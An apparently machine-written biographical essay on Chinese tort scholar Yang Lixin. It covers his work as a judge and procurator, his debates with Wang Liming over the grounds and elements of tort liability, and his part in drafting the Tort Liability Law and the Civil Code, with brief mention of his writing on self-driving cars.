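# Yang Lixin: his career in Chinese civil and tort law, and how he came to write on AI

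## From the courts and the procuratorate to Renmin University

Yang Lixin (杨立新) is a Chinese scholar of civil law, the law of private rights and duties. He specializes in tort law, which determines who must pay when one person harms another outside any contract. He worked in the courts and then in the procuratorate, the state body that prosecutes crimes and also checks the work of the courts, before he became a professor at Renmin University of China in Beijing. He helped make the Tort Liability Law of 2009 and the Civil Code of 2020, and he has written on robots, self-driving cars and AI. Self-driving cars raise the old tort question of who must compensate a person hit by a car. Yang had worked on compensation claims for more than three decades before he wrote about that question for cars without drivers.

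### Chinese tort law when he began

In *试论侵权行为法* ("On tort law"), Liang Huixing (1981) defined a tort as an act that unlawfully infringes another person's rights and causes harm. *侵权损害赔偿必备常识* ("Essentials of tort damages"), a guide for lay readers, gives the example of a fruit seller in Beijing who could not pay local racketeers their protection money. Their leader beat him with a bench, and he spent half a year in hospital, with medical costs of more than 10,000 yuan. The seller's claim for those costs is a tort claim, separate from the attacker's punishment under criminal law.

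The General Principles of the Civil Law, a short statute of 1986, was the main source of Chinese tort law for two decades. Yang explained its scheme in a lecture that appeared in Japanese around 2000, *中国不法行為法の現状およびその主要な学術的観点* ("The present state of Chinese tort law and its main scholarly views"). Article 106 provided for fault liability, under which people paid only if they had acted wrongly or carelessly. It also provided for no-fault liability, under which they paid regardless, but only where a statute said so; pollution and highly dangerous work were the standard cases. Article 132 added equitable liability, which let a court split a loss on grounds of fairness when neither side was at fault. Yang treated fault as the basic rule and the other two as supplements, each with its own range of cases. Other scholars divided the principles differently. Wang Liming, a civil law scholar at Renmin,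 included presumed fault and regarded no-fault liability as a special form of responsibility rather than a principle, while some scholars accepted fault alone.

China had no developed civil law when Yang started work. The Communist government had scrapped the Nationalists' laws around 1950 and borrowed Soviet civil law, and then the Cultural Revolution stopped even that. Yang said that for more than ten years China had neither civil legislation nor civil-law research. *《法学研究》三十年* (Chang Peng'ao, 2008), a survey of thirty years of a leading law journal, also starts from a legal void, which a marriage law, an inheritance law, the General Principles and later statutes filled one by one. Even the need for civil law was in dispute. In *中国法学研究之转型*, Zhang Guangxing (2011) recalled that a strong camp at a meeting in Beijing in August 1979 held that civil law should cover only private matters such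 as marriage, inheritance and small loans, and that dealings between enterprises, or between enterprises and ordinary people, belonged to "economic law".

Zhang blamed the planned economy and China's lack of a civil-law tradition. Yang rejected the second explanation. He argued in his lecture that imperial Chinese law contained a good deal of tort law and used some doctrines, such as deducting a victim's gains from the damages, well before foreign systems did. But he conceded that almost none of it had passed into the modern law, so the disagreement made little difference to a judge in the 1970s.

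China had 116,692 traffic accidents in 1980, which killed 21,818 people, and by 1987 the deaths had risen to 53,439, according to Liang's lecture *中国の道路交通事故賠償法* ("Compensation for road accidents in China"). Liang said that for a long time only administrative agencies dealt with compensation, and when a victim did sue, the court often turned the case away because no law covered it.

### In the courts

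Yang was working in a court by 1975, judging by a footnote in his lecture. He writes there that he had served more than six years in a court before his first article on tort appeared, in the last issue of a journal for 1981. He does not name the court or say where he studied law. A publisher in the north-eastern province of Jilin brought out his early books, so he may have started his career there. The author notes on his articles of 1994, 2000, 2001 and 2011 give his post at the time but nothing about his birth or schooling.

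Yang's approach to scholarship reflects his years in the courts. When civil law returned to the agenda in 1979, the courts already had large numbers of injury and damage claims to hear, but judges had no statutes and little theory for deciding them. Yang turned to tort law in 1980, while he was still working for a court. He later described his method, an unusual one for a professor, as taking a problem from judicial practice, solving it in theory and then proposing a concrete way to handle it.

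His next known post was in the civil division of the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court. He had left by 1994, when a note to his article *新中国侵权法司法解释的现状及思考* in the law journal 法学家 ("The Jurist") identified him as a former judge of that division. The article was about judicial interpretations in tort law. These are general rules that the Supreme People's Court issues on how courts should apply a statute. Some read like regulations, and others are replies to a question from a lower court. The General Principles had, by Yang's description, only a little over a hundred articles for the whole of civil law, so the court had to supply most of the detail through these interpretations.

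Privacy is his best example. The General Principles protected a person's name, portrait and reputation but included no right of privacy, and lawyers noticed the omission almost at once. The Supreme People's Court issued an interpretation that let judges protect privacy as though it were part of reputation. Judges stretched the right of reputation in other cases too. A hospital's managers suspected that one of their doctors, Zhang Lili, was mentally ill and sent the doctor to a psychiatric hospital for compulsory treatment. Zhang sued over the loss of personal freedom, but the court had no such right to apply and decided the case as one about reputation. Scholars then debated the issue, and the later State Compensation Law gave personal freedom its own civil protection. Yang does not say whether he sat on any of these cases.

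He was critical of some of the court's output. In the years after 1986, he recalled, most of the interpretations on damages set limits that disadvantaged victims, and an injured person usually got a few hundred or a few thousand yuan and rarely more than ten thousand. Awards of several hundred thousand yuan had become fairly common by the time of the lecture, but he thought judges still lacked a settled method for calculating them.

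In 1994 he was an associate professor in the law department of Yantai University, in Shandong province. The author notes don't give the dates he arrived or left. By 2000 he was back in state service, this time in the procuratorate rather than the courts.

### Reviewing civil judgments at the Supreme People's Procuratorate

In criminal cases, a Chinese procurator is roughly a prosecutor. Procuratorates also supervise how the courts apply the law, including in lawsuits between private parties. The people's congresses, the highest state bodies, supervise the government, the courts and the procuratorates. Yang defended this arrangement at length in *民事行政诉讼检察监督与司法公正* (2000) ("Procuratorial supervision of civil and administrative litigation and judicial justice"). The journal listed him only as a procurator of the Supreme People's Procuratorate, but he was probably fairly senior, since he mentions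 leading a delegation of Chinese procurators to Thailand that April and accompanying Vietnam's procurator-general on a visit to China.

Procurators could challenge a civil judgment that had already taken legal effect by filing a formal objection called a protest (抗诉). Shi Xiaoshen (1992), in *人民检察院的民事抗诉与再审人民法院的审级*, quoted the four grounds in the Civil Procedure Law: the main evidence was insufficient; the court had misapplied the law; the court had violated procedure in a way that might have affected the result; or a judge had taken bribes or bent the law for private ends. The court had to retry a case after a protest, but it could reach the same result again.

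According to Yang's figures for 1991 to 1999, procuratorates across the country received 283,521 civil and administrative cases, opened a review in 109,388 and protested in 34,778. The courts finished 16,490 retrials, and in 13,566 of them (82 per cent) they changed the judgment, sent the case back for a new trial or brought the parties to a settlement. Yang relied heavily on that percentage. It is good evidence that the procuratorates did not protest frivolously, but much weaker evidence about Chinese judgments in general, because the procuratorates had picked out the cases they thought were wrongly decided, and a settlement need not mean that the first court was wrong. The courts had also finished fewer than half as many retrials as there were protests.

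Many people wanted to abolish the system. Yang, a former judge himself, observed that most of them were judges. Opponents argued that foreign prosecutors had no such power, that a protest put the state on one side of a private dispute, and that outside review of judgments weakened the independence of the courts.

On the first point, he answered with examples from foreign law. He counted at least 59 articles of the French Civil Code that gave prosecutors some role in civil matters, and he found narrower roles in Germany, Japan, England and the United States. In the Chiang Mai regional office in Thailand, which his delegation had visited, 11 of the 20 prosecutors worked on civil litigation. But he admitted that these systems mostly let prosecutors start or join a lawsuit, and that few provided separately for a protest against a final judgment. As far as I can tell, his examples prove that prosecutors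 elsewhere take part in civil cases, which is not quite what the critics had denied.

Yang answered the objection about equal parties by separating the aim of a protest from its effect. A procurator, he wrote, is not the complainant's agent and must not try to win the case for anyone; if one side gains from a protest, that is a by-product of correcting the law. He also argued that the constitution gave independence to the courts as institutions rather than to individual judges, and protected them from interference by administrative bodies, organisations and individuals. In his view supervision was not interference, or else the people's congresses could not supervise the courts either. That argument works within the Chinese constitution. He also gave an assurance that procurators who keep the right guiding principles in mind will do the courts no harm, which is less convincing because it relies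 on critics trusting the body they were worried about.

Some critics questioned whether a civil judgment can be wrong at all. They held that both the facts and the law in a civil case are uncertain, so no single judgment is correct and a procurator who protests merely prefers his own reading. Yang agreed that a case may have more than one correct outcome, but not that every outcome is therefore correct. He argued that a judge who ignores the rules of evidence or a mandatory provision of the law has made a mistake that an outsider can identify. He added that such mistakes were not rare, because some Chinese judges decided cases as favours and others meant well but lacked the training.

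Yang also criticized the system from the inside. Only a procuratorate above the court that had given the final judgment could protest, so cases piled up in the provincial capitals and Beijing, while the local offices, which had most of the staff, could not act. Courts and procuratorates had argued for ten years over whether a procurator could call for the case file. Yang wanted eight methods of supervision instead of one, including public interest lawsuits by procuratorates and written suggestions to a court. By 2016 the statute provided for suggestions as well as protests. Yang Huixin, a scholar at the National Prosecutors College, argued in *论我国民事检察权的运行方式与功能承担* (2016) that the suggestion was the better instrument for supervising judges, and that the protest should serve only to give the parties a remedy, because its two purposes interfered with each other.

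### Renmin University

Yang moved to Renmin University between the middle of 2000 and the autumn of 2001. An article from the first date lists him as a procurator, and Yang and Yang Fan's *最高人民法院《关于确定民事侵权精神损害赔偿责任若干问题的解释》释评* (2001) lists him as a professor and supervisor of doctoral students at Renmin's law school. The second article is a commentary on a new interpretation from his old court, the Supreme People's Court, about damages for mental distress. In his lecture he had already complained that the General Principles gave people with bodily injuries no money for distress, and that piecemeal rules had since helped the victims of road accidents, unlawful state action and bad consumer goods, but hardly anyone else.

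By 2011 he was also director of Renmin's research centre for civil and commercial law. In an article that year, *《侵权责任法》应对大规模侵权的举措* ("Measures in the Tort Liability Law against mass torts"), he argued that the new statute already had the means to deal with cases in which one wrongful act, or many of the same kind, injures a very large number of people. In 2018 he published an English book on Chinese tort law in Vienna. The Institute for European Tort Law, writing about the book in *Chinese Tort Law*, described him as a professor at Renmin.

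## His books on tort law and the societies he helped to lead

Yang published his first article on tort, 关于处理民事损害赔偿案件的几个问题 ("Some questions on handling civil damages cases"), in 1981. It was about court work and appeared in 法学研究, the journal that had printed Liang Huixing's essay on tort earlier that year. Liang began with the Code of Hammurabi and with blood revenge, which gradually gave way to payments of horses or cattle negotiated between the two families. Yang's title suggests a more practical article, closer to advice for judges. He recalled in his lecture, printed in a comparative law journal at Waseda University in Tokyo, that the article had been fairly influential.

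### The books

Yang wrote his first book, 侵权损害赔偿 ("Tort Damages"), in 1985 and 1986, as the General Principles of the Civil Law were taking shape. He could find fewer than a hundred articles to draw on, and textbooks gave tort only a few pages each. He describes "Tort Damages" as the first research book on tort in mainland China. The year is uncertain, since one footnote in the lecture dates the book to 1987 and another to 1988.

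In 1990 the same publisher, Jilin People's Press, brought out his 侵权特别法通论 ("General Treatise on Special Tort Statutes"). The General Principles had only a few articles on each kind of wrong, and a growing number of other statutes contained compensation rules, which Yang called "special tort law". By the time of the lecture, these included a statute on state compensation and scattered provisions in the laws on consumers, unfair competition, women, minors and the environment. He thought they supplemented the general rules, and he said that many scholars had accepted this account.

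Administrative regulations added further rules, which could leave victims worse off. A 1986 regulation on medical accidents limited the damages a patient could recover and restricted the expert appraisal of what had gone wrong. Yang blamed it for leaving many injured patients without full compensation.

His largest work is 侵权法论 ("On Tort Law"), from 1998. He tried to keep it as short as possible, but it ran to more than 700,000 characters, and he felt he had not said everything. The subject had grown a great deal in twelve years, and much of the growth came from abroad. Yang said that scholars in Taiwan had been far ahead of the mainland until the late 1980s, and that mainlanders could read them without translation. He considered Japan the strongest influence among the civil-law countries. He also said that American law was partly the source of the product liability rule in the General Principles,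 which makes producers and sellers pay for harm from defective goods. The book also has a chapter on tort law in traditional China.

Japan's National Diet Library lists a 933-page fourth edition from June 2011, less than a year after the Tort Liability Law took effect. It has a different publisher, the People's Court Press. CiNii, a catalogue of Japanese university libraries, also lists a 2012 casebook on the new statute, edited by Yang Lixin, and a 2013 textbook on the general part of civil law. The name is common, but the subjects make it likely that both books are his.

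*Tort Liability Law of China* appeared in English in 2018, translated by Zhu Wang and Chunhua Dong. In a project that ran from 2016 to 2018, the Institute for European Tort Law in Vienna and a partner centre checked the translation and worked with Yang to adapt the text for European readers. The book was the institute's first in English on Chinese tort law. A German journal of comparative and private international law published a five-page review of it, Röseler's *Yang, Lixin* (2020).

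### Fault, no fault and fairness

A tort theory has to explain why a person should pay and what the victim has to prove. On the first question, Yang followed the General Principles and held that fault, no-fault and equitable liability each govern their own set of cases.

Yang wrote two books on tort with Wang Liming, his best-known opponent. One of them, 民法·侵权行为法 ("Civil Law: Tort"), dates from 1993, according to a footnote in Zhang Xinbao's *侵权行为法的一般条款* (2001) ("The general clause of tort law"). Wang's list of grounds for liability included presumed fault where Yang's included no-fault liability.

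Suppose a flowerpot falls from a balcony and hits a passer-by. Under ordinary fault liability, the passer-by must show what the owner did wrong. Under presumed fault, the owner must pay unless they can show that they kept the pot properly. Under no-fault liability, the owner must pay even if they can show this. Wang Weiguo (1982), in *试论民事责任的过错推定* ("On the presumption of fault in civil liability"), had recommended the presumption because judges accepted the fault principle in theory but often ignored it in practice, partly because they lacked a workable method. He described the presumption as a way of applying the fault principle. On that view, it needs no separate place in the list, which favours Yang's version over Wang Liming's.

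Keeping his three sets of cases apart was the harder problem for Yang, as road accidents show. Article 123 of the General Principles imposed liability for highly dangerous activities, including high-speed vehicles, and most scholars read it as a no-fault rule. Qimuti (2001), in *中国社会の変容と不法行為法* ("Social change in China and tort law"), reported that the prevailing view applied it to cars. Other scholars argued that a car is less dangerous than a train or an aircraft, and relied instead on a traffic regulation in force from 1992. That regulation adopted fault liability but made even a blameless driver bear part of the loss, which these scholars explained as equitable liability. A single collision could therefore fall under any of Yang's three grounds, depending on which view one took. In the thirteen decisions that Qimuti collected, the courts relied mainly on fault and the traffic rules, and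 did not use Article 123.

One of those decisions rests on both fault and fairness. In 1992 a court in Yiwu, Zhejiang province, heard a case about an unlicensed man who had overturned his motor tricycle while learning to drive it and had broken its brakes. Two others helped him for free, one steering the damaged tricycle while the other towed it with a rope. The tricycle slid to the right and killed a pedestrian. The court found the helpers at fault for towing it illegally and the owner at fault for breaking traffic rules. It added that the owner also owed compensation on grounds of fairness, because he had benefited from the free help. Under Yang's scheme, the court should not have considered fairness once it had found fault. The judges seem to have used it as extra support for a result they had already reached.

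Concerns about fairness also influence cases where a defendant has done little or nothing wrong. *Tort Law Heterodoxy in China*, a chapter that draws on earlier work by R. E. Stern and colleagues (2023), describes a drowning in a company's fishpond. The trial court held the victim's family mainly responsible but, after likening the pond to a public place, still ordered the company to pay 20 per cent of the damages, about 65,000 yuan. The appeal court rejected that comparison. It also remarked that the company, which had withdrawn an offer of money, had acted in line with "formal justice", a phrase that suggests some discomfort with the result of the formal rules.

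Yang listed equitable liability as a separate ground of liability, and the statute supported him. He was less successful in defining its limits, and nobody else seems to have managed it either. In *The Three Myths of Tort Law in the Chinese Civil Code*, Hao Jiang still counts when and how far courts may impose it among the unsolved problems of Chinese tort law.

### Three elements or four

On the second question, Yang held that a victim must prove an unlawful act, damage, a causal link between them, and fault, except in no-fault liability, where fault need not be proved. Wang Liming and Kong Xiangjun, another tort scholar, thought damage, causation and fault were enough. Yang traced the three-element test to French law and the four-element test to German and Soviet law. Liang's 1981 definition of a tort already included the word "unlawfully", so Wang was the one proposing a change.

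In one case from Qimuti's collection, a bus was passing through roadworks early in the morning, on a national road where a four-metre strip had been left open. When a cyclist appeared ahead, the driver braked and pulled to the right, but the bus slid off the slippery road and eight passengers died. The traffic police held both the bus owner and the road contractor responsible. In 1995 the intermediate court in Luzhou, Sichuan province, held only the bus owner liable, because the driver had been speeding, had not switched on the fog lights or full beam, and had mishandled the emergency. The contractor had put up safety signs, and the court found that it had acted lawfully.

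The reasoning about the contractor fits Yang's test. Eight people died, and the narrowed road arguably helped cause their deaths, but the claim fails without an unlawful act, so the court doesn't have to decide whether the contractor was careless.

Wang would have gone straight to that question. He may well have reached the same result, because the signs and the lawful work also count in the contractor's favour under his test. But the families would have less to prove. They could argue that a careful contractor would not have left a slippery four-metre strip open to buses and bicycles in poor light, or would have posted someone to direct traffic. If they won that argument, they would need to prove nothing more about the contractor's conduct. Under the four-element test, as the Luzhou court applied it, they would also have to show that leaving the road in that state was unlawful, although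 the contractor had apparently broken no rule.

Whether the two tests differ depends on what "unlawful" means. If it means breaking a specific rule, people who follow the rules but act carelessly are not liable under Yang's test. If causing a death is unlawful in itself unless the law excuses it, the contractor's conduct is already unlawful, so fault decides the case and the two tests give the same answer.

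Unlawfulness adds nothing to the claim against the bus owner, because the speeding was both the unlawful act and the fault. Qimuti found the same pattern in ordinary collision cases, where courts went directly from a breach of the traffic rules to liability without separately asking what the driver could have foreseen. This gives Wang some support, since it suggests that judges were treating two elements as one. Qimuti thought the courts moved too quickly, because many traffic rules serve policy purposes and a driver can break one without being careless.

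A case from Hubei province shows another danger. A minibus crossed the middle of the road at night and hit a small tractor whose driver had no licence, injuring three people. The police split the blame equally. The court threw out that decision because the tractor driver had seen the minibus and made room for it, and his missing licence had not caused the crash.

Competition between businesses is probably the best case for keeping unlawfulness as a separate requirement. Suppose a baker opens a shop opposite another baker and deliberately takes half of the customers. The newcomer has intentionally caused damage, yet nobody thinks that the newcomer should pay. Yang can simply say that competition is lawful, but Wang must say that a person who meant to cause the loss was not legally at fault, which still depends on whether the conduct was lawful.

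The dispute mattered more once China began writing a civil code. Zhang Xinbao proposed opening the tort part with a general clause whose elements every claimant would have to satisfy, so the number of elements would affect every tort claim. The scheme described here is the one Yang defended around 2000, well before the texts were enacted.

He treated the calculation of damages as a separate part of the theory, and considered it the most practical part. By his account, writers generally accepted five rules. The victim should get full compensation, it should be in money or property, it should be reduced for the victim's own fault and for any gain from the event, and the court should also consider the parties' finances. He thought judges mishandled two formulas that convert a future loss, such as a breadwinner's income, into a lump sum today. The Hoffmann method discounts at simple interest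 and the Leibniz method at compound interest. For 10,000 yuan due in twenty years, at 5 per cent, the Hoffmann method gives 10,000 ÷ (1 + 20 × 0.05) = 5,000 yuan, and the Leibniz method gives 10,000 ÷ 1.05²⁰, or about 3,769 yuan.

### The societies

Yang and Wang also helped to lead the same learned society. Chinese civil lawyers had long had a research society inside the China Law Society, the official body that supervises such groups. In June 2011 the China Law Society told its research societies to register as separate legal persons within a year. Yang reported on the preparations to the new society's founding congress in Nanjing in the spring of 2012, according to the society's bulletin, 中国民法学研究会 (2012). The 150 delegates and their new council elected Wang president and Yang one of fourteen vice-presidents.

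The ballot had exactly as many candidates as posts, so the vote is weak evidence of his standing. The nominations are better evidence, because 36 members of the old standing council had chosen the candidates by secret ballot the previous November. Yang kept the post for at least a decade. Jiang Anjie's (2022) newspaper report on that year's annual meeting, *中国法学会民法学研究会2022年年会举行*, still lists him as a vice-president and as one of the main speakers.

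The society connected professors with the state. In his report to the congress, Wang credited the society's predecessor with advising on draft statutes, including the Tort Liability Law, and with training judges, procurators and lawyers to apply new ones. In August 2011 the predecessor had also held a meeting in Tianjin, jointly with a research society on court practice, about tort cases that remained difficult under the new law. Wang wanted the members to write an article-by-article commentary on all of China's civil legislation, because he thought scholars should now spend more time interpreting statutes than proposing them.

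The work also extended to East Asia. In August 2011, the old society and Fudan University brought more than fifty tort scholars to Shanghai from China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Macau, Japan and South Korea, and from as far away as Austria and the United States. They discussed whether the region could have a uniform model tort law, a non-binding text that legislators can copy from. That December, Chinese and Korean civil lawyers held a first East Asian civil law congress in Seoul. Yang was still active in this circle in 2025, when the University of Macau's *The 13th Asia Pacific Civil Law Forum Tentative Program* (2025) listed him as a speaker on local Chinese rules for accidents with self-driving cars.

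Renmin University's research centre for civil and commercial law, which Yang directed by 2011, founded the World Tort Law Society in 2012 with the Institute for European Tort Law and the European Centre of Tort and Insurance Law. The society first met on 14 and 15 September 2013 in the north-eastern city of Harbin, according to the University of Graz's *Gründung der World Tort Law Society* (2013). Membership was by invitation, and NYU Law's *Catherine Sharkey presents at the World Tort Law Society inaugural conference* (2013) put it at about 25 leading scholars.

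The society's members began with product liability. Sharkey, a founding member from New York University, presented a case study on contaminated blood products in the United States and Canada. The World Tort Law Society (2013) published the conference papers in Chinese and English. In 2017, Yang, Helmut Koziol, Michael Green, Mark Lunney and Ken Oliphant published a 610-page book they had edited, *Product Liability: Fundamental Questions in a Comparative Perspective*. The members planned to discuss motor accidents in Vienna in 2015, and the Institute for European Tort Law lists road traffic accidents and personality rights in the information age as the society's further projects.

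## His part in the Tort Liability Law and the Civil Code

In China, officials rather than professors write the final text of a statute. The Legislative Affairs Commission, the permanent legal staff of the National People's Congress (the legislature), invites scholars to meetings, asks some of them for complete drafts and decides what to use. According to Zhang Hongtao's 2014 paper *民法典学者建议稿信息结构及其参与者的社会网络* ("The scholars' drafts of the civil code and their authors' social network"), a scholars' draft usually becomes a "group draft", then an "office draft", and finally the draft that goes to the legislature.

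According to Zhang Hongtao, the scholars got very little public money for this work and no credit as authors. Team leaders therefore recruited people they already knew. Wang Liming's team for a draft civil code had 30 members, at least 23 of whom had doctorates from Renmin's law school.

Individual drafters are not credited, so it is hard to say who wrote what. A professor who "participated in drafting" a law may have written fifty of its articles or spoken once at a seminar. The firmest evidence of Yang's role comes from a meeting he reported on and proposals he published under his own name.

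### The 2002 draft

The government had already tried to write a civil code in 1954, 1962 and 1979. A new drafting group started work in March 1998. Liang Huixing, a member of the project, said that contract law would come first, then property law, and the whole code by 2010 (quoted in Chen Yufeng and Xu Shaohua, 2007, *不可求解的一道方程式*, "An unsolvable equation"). After China joined the World Trade Organization, Li Peng, the head of the legislature, demanded a complete draft by the end of 2002. Xu Guodong, another civil lawyer, called this draft the "retirement code", because Li wanted it finished before he stepped down.

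On 11 January 2002 the Commission called together a group of Beijing civil lawyers and divided up the work. Yu Min (around 2002) lists the assignments in *中国民法・不法行為法の起草について* ("On drafting China's civil law and tort law"). Liang received the general part and the general rules on obligations. Wang Liming received tort and personality rights, which protect such things as a person's name, reputation and privacy. The Commission also asked Renmin's law school for a draft of the tort part, and the school produced one with 239 articles. Yu was working on a rival draft, with 97 articles, at the Institute of Law of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences.

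Yang had recently arrived at Renmin. The Commission held an expert meeting on the two parts assigned to Wang Liming, and Yang wrote the summary of the discussion. Yu relies on that summary throughout his lecture. Yu names Wang Liming as the person responsible for the tort part and credits the 239 articles to a Renmin drafting group, but doesn't say whether Yang belonged to it.

The experts disagreed about where tort belonged in the code. Continental codes usually put it in the law of obligations, next to contracts and debts. Yang's summary set out four reasons for giving it a separate book:

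- Tort has remedies, such as an apology, that do not resemble the payment of a debt.
- A code built around rights needs a part that protects them.
- Tort law guides judges, and Chinese judges needed more detailed rules than European ones because many were poorly trained.
- It is a law of liability in general, and compensation is only one form of liability.

Yu rejected all this. If new and difficult problems justified a separate book, he wrote, contract law would have to leave the law of obligations too. He also argued that a court could not really force anyone to apologize and could only announce the facts itself. He thought the remedy for poor judges was better selection and training, since no statute could turn a judge into a computer's processor.

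Yu had the stronger argument on logic, but the legislature chose to treat tort separately, passing a tort statute in 2009 and later giving tort its own book in the Civil Code. The legislature came closer to Yu's side on length. Some experts at the Commission's meeting had praised the 239 articles because ordinary people could look up their own case, but the 2009 statute had 92 articles and the tort book has 95.

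Zhang Hongtao criticized the scholars' drafts for borrowing from foreign codes and neglecting Chinese life, but he had examined only the family-law parts. The tort drafters did at least some fieldwork. Before writing a rule on electric shocks, Yu's colleagues visited a power station in Shandong. They learned that current at 10,000 volts or more can jump to a person who has not touched anything, and concluded that the Supreme People's Court was wrong to set the threshold for "high voltage" at 1,000 volts.

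The legislature's Standing Committee considered the draft code once, in December 2002, and then went back to passing separate statutes.

### The Tort Liability Law

Wang Shengming, who ran the Commission's civil law office, explained how he had dealt with the main disputes in *中国民事立法の最新状況* ("The latest state of civil legislation in China", around 2010). Some judges and scholars wanted to copy German law, which protects rights more strongly than other interests. He refused because he had never found a way to tell the two apart in any textbook. For example, a 1982 procedure law mentioned "privacy" without calling it a right. The statute therefore protects "civil rights and interests" together. Other scholars wanted the statute to cover harm done by officials using their public powers, but he neither included nor excluded such cases.

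He also had to decide on the grounds of liability. In 2008 the courts accepted 992,000 tort cases, about 370,000 of them over traffic accidents. About 41 per cent of the total came under presumed fault or no-fault liability, so he ruled out a statute based on ordinary fault alone. Article 6 of the Tort Liability Law covers fault and, in its second paragraph, presumed fault. Article 7 covers no-fault liability. Loss-sharing on grounds of fairness is in Article 24, among the rules on damages.

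This arrangement is closer to Yang's theory than to Wang Liming's, because it gives no-fault liability its own article and treats presumed fault as a kind of fault. But Yang had treated fairness as a third ground of liability, alongside fault and no-fault, and the statute reduced it to a rule about who bears a loss.

The statute also addressed two complaints from Yang's lecture, about the lack of compensation for mental distress and the limits on what patients could recover. Article 22 allows damages for serious distress. Wang Shengming pointed out that no Chinese statute had clearly done this before. Article 54 makes a hospital pay when it or its staff are at fault, and the chapter on medical harm sets no lower scale of damages for patients. These changes are weak evidence of Yang's influence, though, because many lawyers wanted them and the Supreme People's Court's 2001 interpretation already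 covered distress.

The law is easier to compare with the two drafts of 2002, for example on punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's actual loss and are meant to punish. Suppose a dairy knowingly sells a bad tin of milk powder for 20 yuan, and a child needs treatment costing 100,000 yuan. Under the Renmin draft, the family could claim twice the price of the tin, or 40 yuan. The Institute's draft allowed up to three times the loss, or 300,000 yuan, but only for intentional harm, whether or not a product caused it.

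Article 47 of the statute combines elements of each. Like the Renmin draft, it covers only defective products, but it drops the link to the price and sets no multiple. It applies only if the maker or seller knew of the defect and the victim died or suffered serious damage to health.

Many other scholars tried to influence the law. Hou Guoyue (2009) published a complete 426-page alternative, *中国侵权法立法建议稿及理由* ("A proposed Chinese tort law, with reasons"), presenting what he called the position of the south-west. Among the professors, Wang Liming has the best-documented claim to have influenced the law, at least for the 2002 stage. Yang belonged to the circle of civil lawyers whose research society advised on the bill. Wang Shengming rarely names the scholars whose suggestions he discusses, so his account is not enough to establish which articles, if any, came from Yang.

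### Mass torts

A year after the statute took effect, Yang defended it in a 2011 article on mass torts, cases where one wrong or several similar ones harm very many people. He wrote that these cases call for prevention and punishment as well as huge compensation. He thought the statute provided for all three through its scope, grounds of liability, elements and types of tort.

Wang Shengming mentions the contaminated milk powder sold by the dairy company Sanlu as one of the scandals behind the law, and the case illustrates how it works. Under Article 41, parents would not have to prove that the dairy had been careless, only that the powder was defective and had harmed their child. Article 46 requires a recall, and Article 47 allows punitive damages. If the dairy also owes fines, Article 4 gives the victims' compensation priority over them. If several children die, Article 17 lets a court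 award the same sum for each, whereas the usual calculation gave different amounts for city and country people. Many Chinese resented that difference as putting a price on lives.

Yang's argument is weaker where several companies are involved. Article 17 applies when "the same tort" kills several people. If three dairies separately sell bad powder, there are three torts, so the article does not clearly allow one sum for all the victims, although Yang's definition covers this situation. Parents also may not know which brand made their child ill. When nobody can tell who did the harm, Article 10 makes everyone who endangered the victim liable, but the parents would still have to show that each dairy's powder had put their child at risk.

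The bigger problem is whether victims would be paid. Sanlu went bankrupt, and a victim's priority over fines is worth little once the company has no money left. The statute provides no compensation fund for product victims and no procedure for hearing thousands of claims together. Yang had claimed only that courts could apply the statute to mass torts, and he was largely right when it comes to who is liable and for what.

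### Yang's draft for the Civil Code

The Communist Party put the civil code back on the agenda in 2014. The Commission led the work, together with the Supreme People's Court, the Supreme People's Procuratorate, the Ministry of Justice, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China Law Society. The legislature passed the general part in 2017, and the Commission then turned the existing statutes into six further books, as Wang Chen (2020), a vice-chairman of the Standing Committee, described in his official explanation of the draft, *关于《中华人民共和国民法典（草案）》的说明*. The legislature adopted the whole code of 1,260 articles in May 2020.

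Individual scholars had no formal role in this process. In *法典编纂的过程管理及程序化转型* ("Managing codification and giving it a fixed procedure"), Liu Fengjing (2025) proposed a national committee of scholars and practitioners for future codes. He also doubted that consulting the public more than ten times had been worth the effort.

The Commission held early seminars on the general part of the Civil Code on 28 January and 31 March 2015. In response, Yang revised his own draft. He explained the new version, which people online called "Yang Lixin 2.0", in a 2015 article, *民法总则编的框架结构及应当规定的主要问题* ("The structure of the general part and the main issues it should cover"). The general part contains rules that apply across the whole code, and several of his proposals affected tort claims.

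Yang wanted the chapter on civil liability to include special rules for the internet and to add injunctions, court orders to stop harmful conduct. The legislature kept the internet rules in the tort book instead. Under the 2009 statute, a platform that received a complaint about a user's post had to take necessary measures, such as deleting the post, or share liability for any further harm. Articles 1195 and 1196 of the Civil Code add more detailed rules on complaints and how the platform must pass them on. The legislature put injunctions in Article 997, which is narrower than the general remedy Yang had in mind. It lets people ask a court to stop a violation of their personality rights when delay would cause lasting damage.

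He also wanted the law to treat unborn children as already born when protecting their interests, unless they were later stillborn. A child injured in the womb could then claim damages. Article 16 adopts much the same idea, though it mentions only inheritance and gifts by name. The legislature did not adopt his presumption that conception took place 300 days before birth.

His most ambitious proposal was a chapter on the objects of rights, the things and interests that people can have rights over. Chinese drafts had contained such rules until 1956 but no longer did by 1963. Yang blamed the political campaign against "rightists" in those years and the influence of Soviet law, which dropped its own rules in 1961. He noted that Russia had restored them in 1994, while China was still following the old Soviet model. Drafts by Liang, Wang Liming and Xu Guodong all included the subject, so Yang could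 fairly call it the prevailing view, but the legislature left the chapter out.

One part of that chapter survived in a weaker form. Yang wanted the law to treat online property as things, so that a player could own a sword in a computer game in much the same way as a bicycle. Article 127 protects data and virtual property only in principle and leaves the details to other laws.

The Civil Code did not adopt Yang's classification of legal persons, which are organizations that can hold rights and duties in their own name. He had called the 2002 draft irresponsible for not classifying them at all. Yang wanted to separate associations, which are made up of members, from foundations, which consist of property set aside for a purpose. He complained that judges were applying the rules for associations to private non-profit bodies that had no members. The code instead distinguishes profit-making,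 non-profit and "special" legal persons.

### Changes to the tort book

The Commission presented the tort book with the other new books in August 2018. The book kept most of the 2009 statute, but scholars had long discussed some of its additions. The Institute's 2002 draft had allowed people to protect their own rights by force in some cases. Yu opposed this provision, although it was in his own team's draft. He gave the example of restaurant staff beating a customer who leaves without paying, and thought they should call the police. Article 1177 now permits self-help, but only in an emergency and within limits. For instance, the restaurant may hold the customer's belongings if it immediately asks the authorities to deal with the matter.

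The change to loss-sharing went against Yang's theory. Suppose a woman politely asks a man to stop smoking in a lift, and he becomes upset and dies of a heart attack. Neither is at fault. Article 24 of the 2009 statute let a court divide the loss "based on the actual situations", so a sympathetic judge could try to make the woman pay something. Article 1186 of the Civil Code allows loss-sharing only where another legal provision calls for it, and none does in her case. One provision that does makes people who black out through no fault of their own and injure someone pay according to their means.

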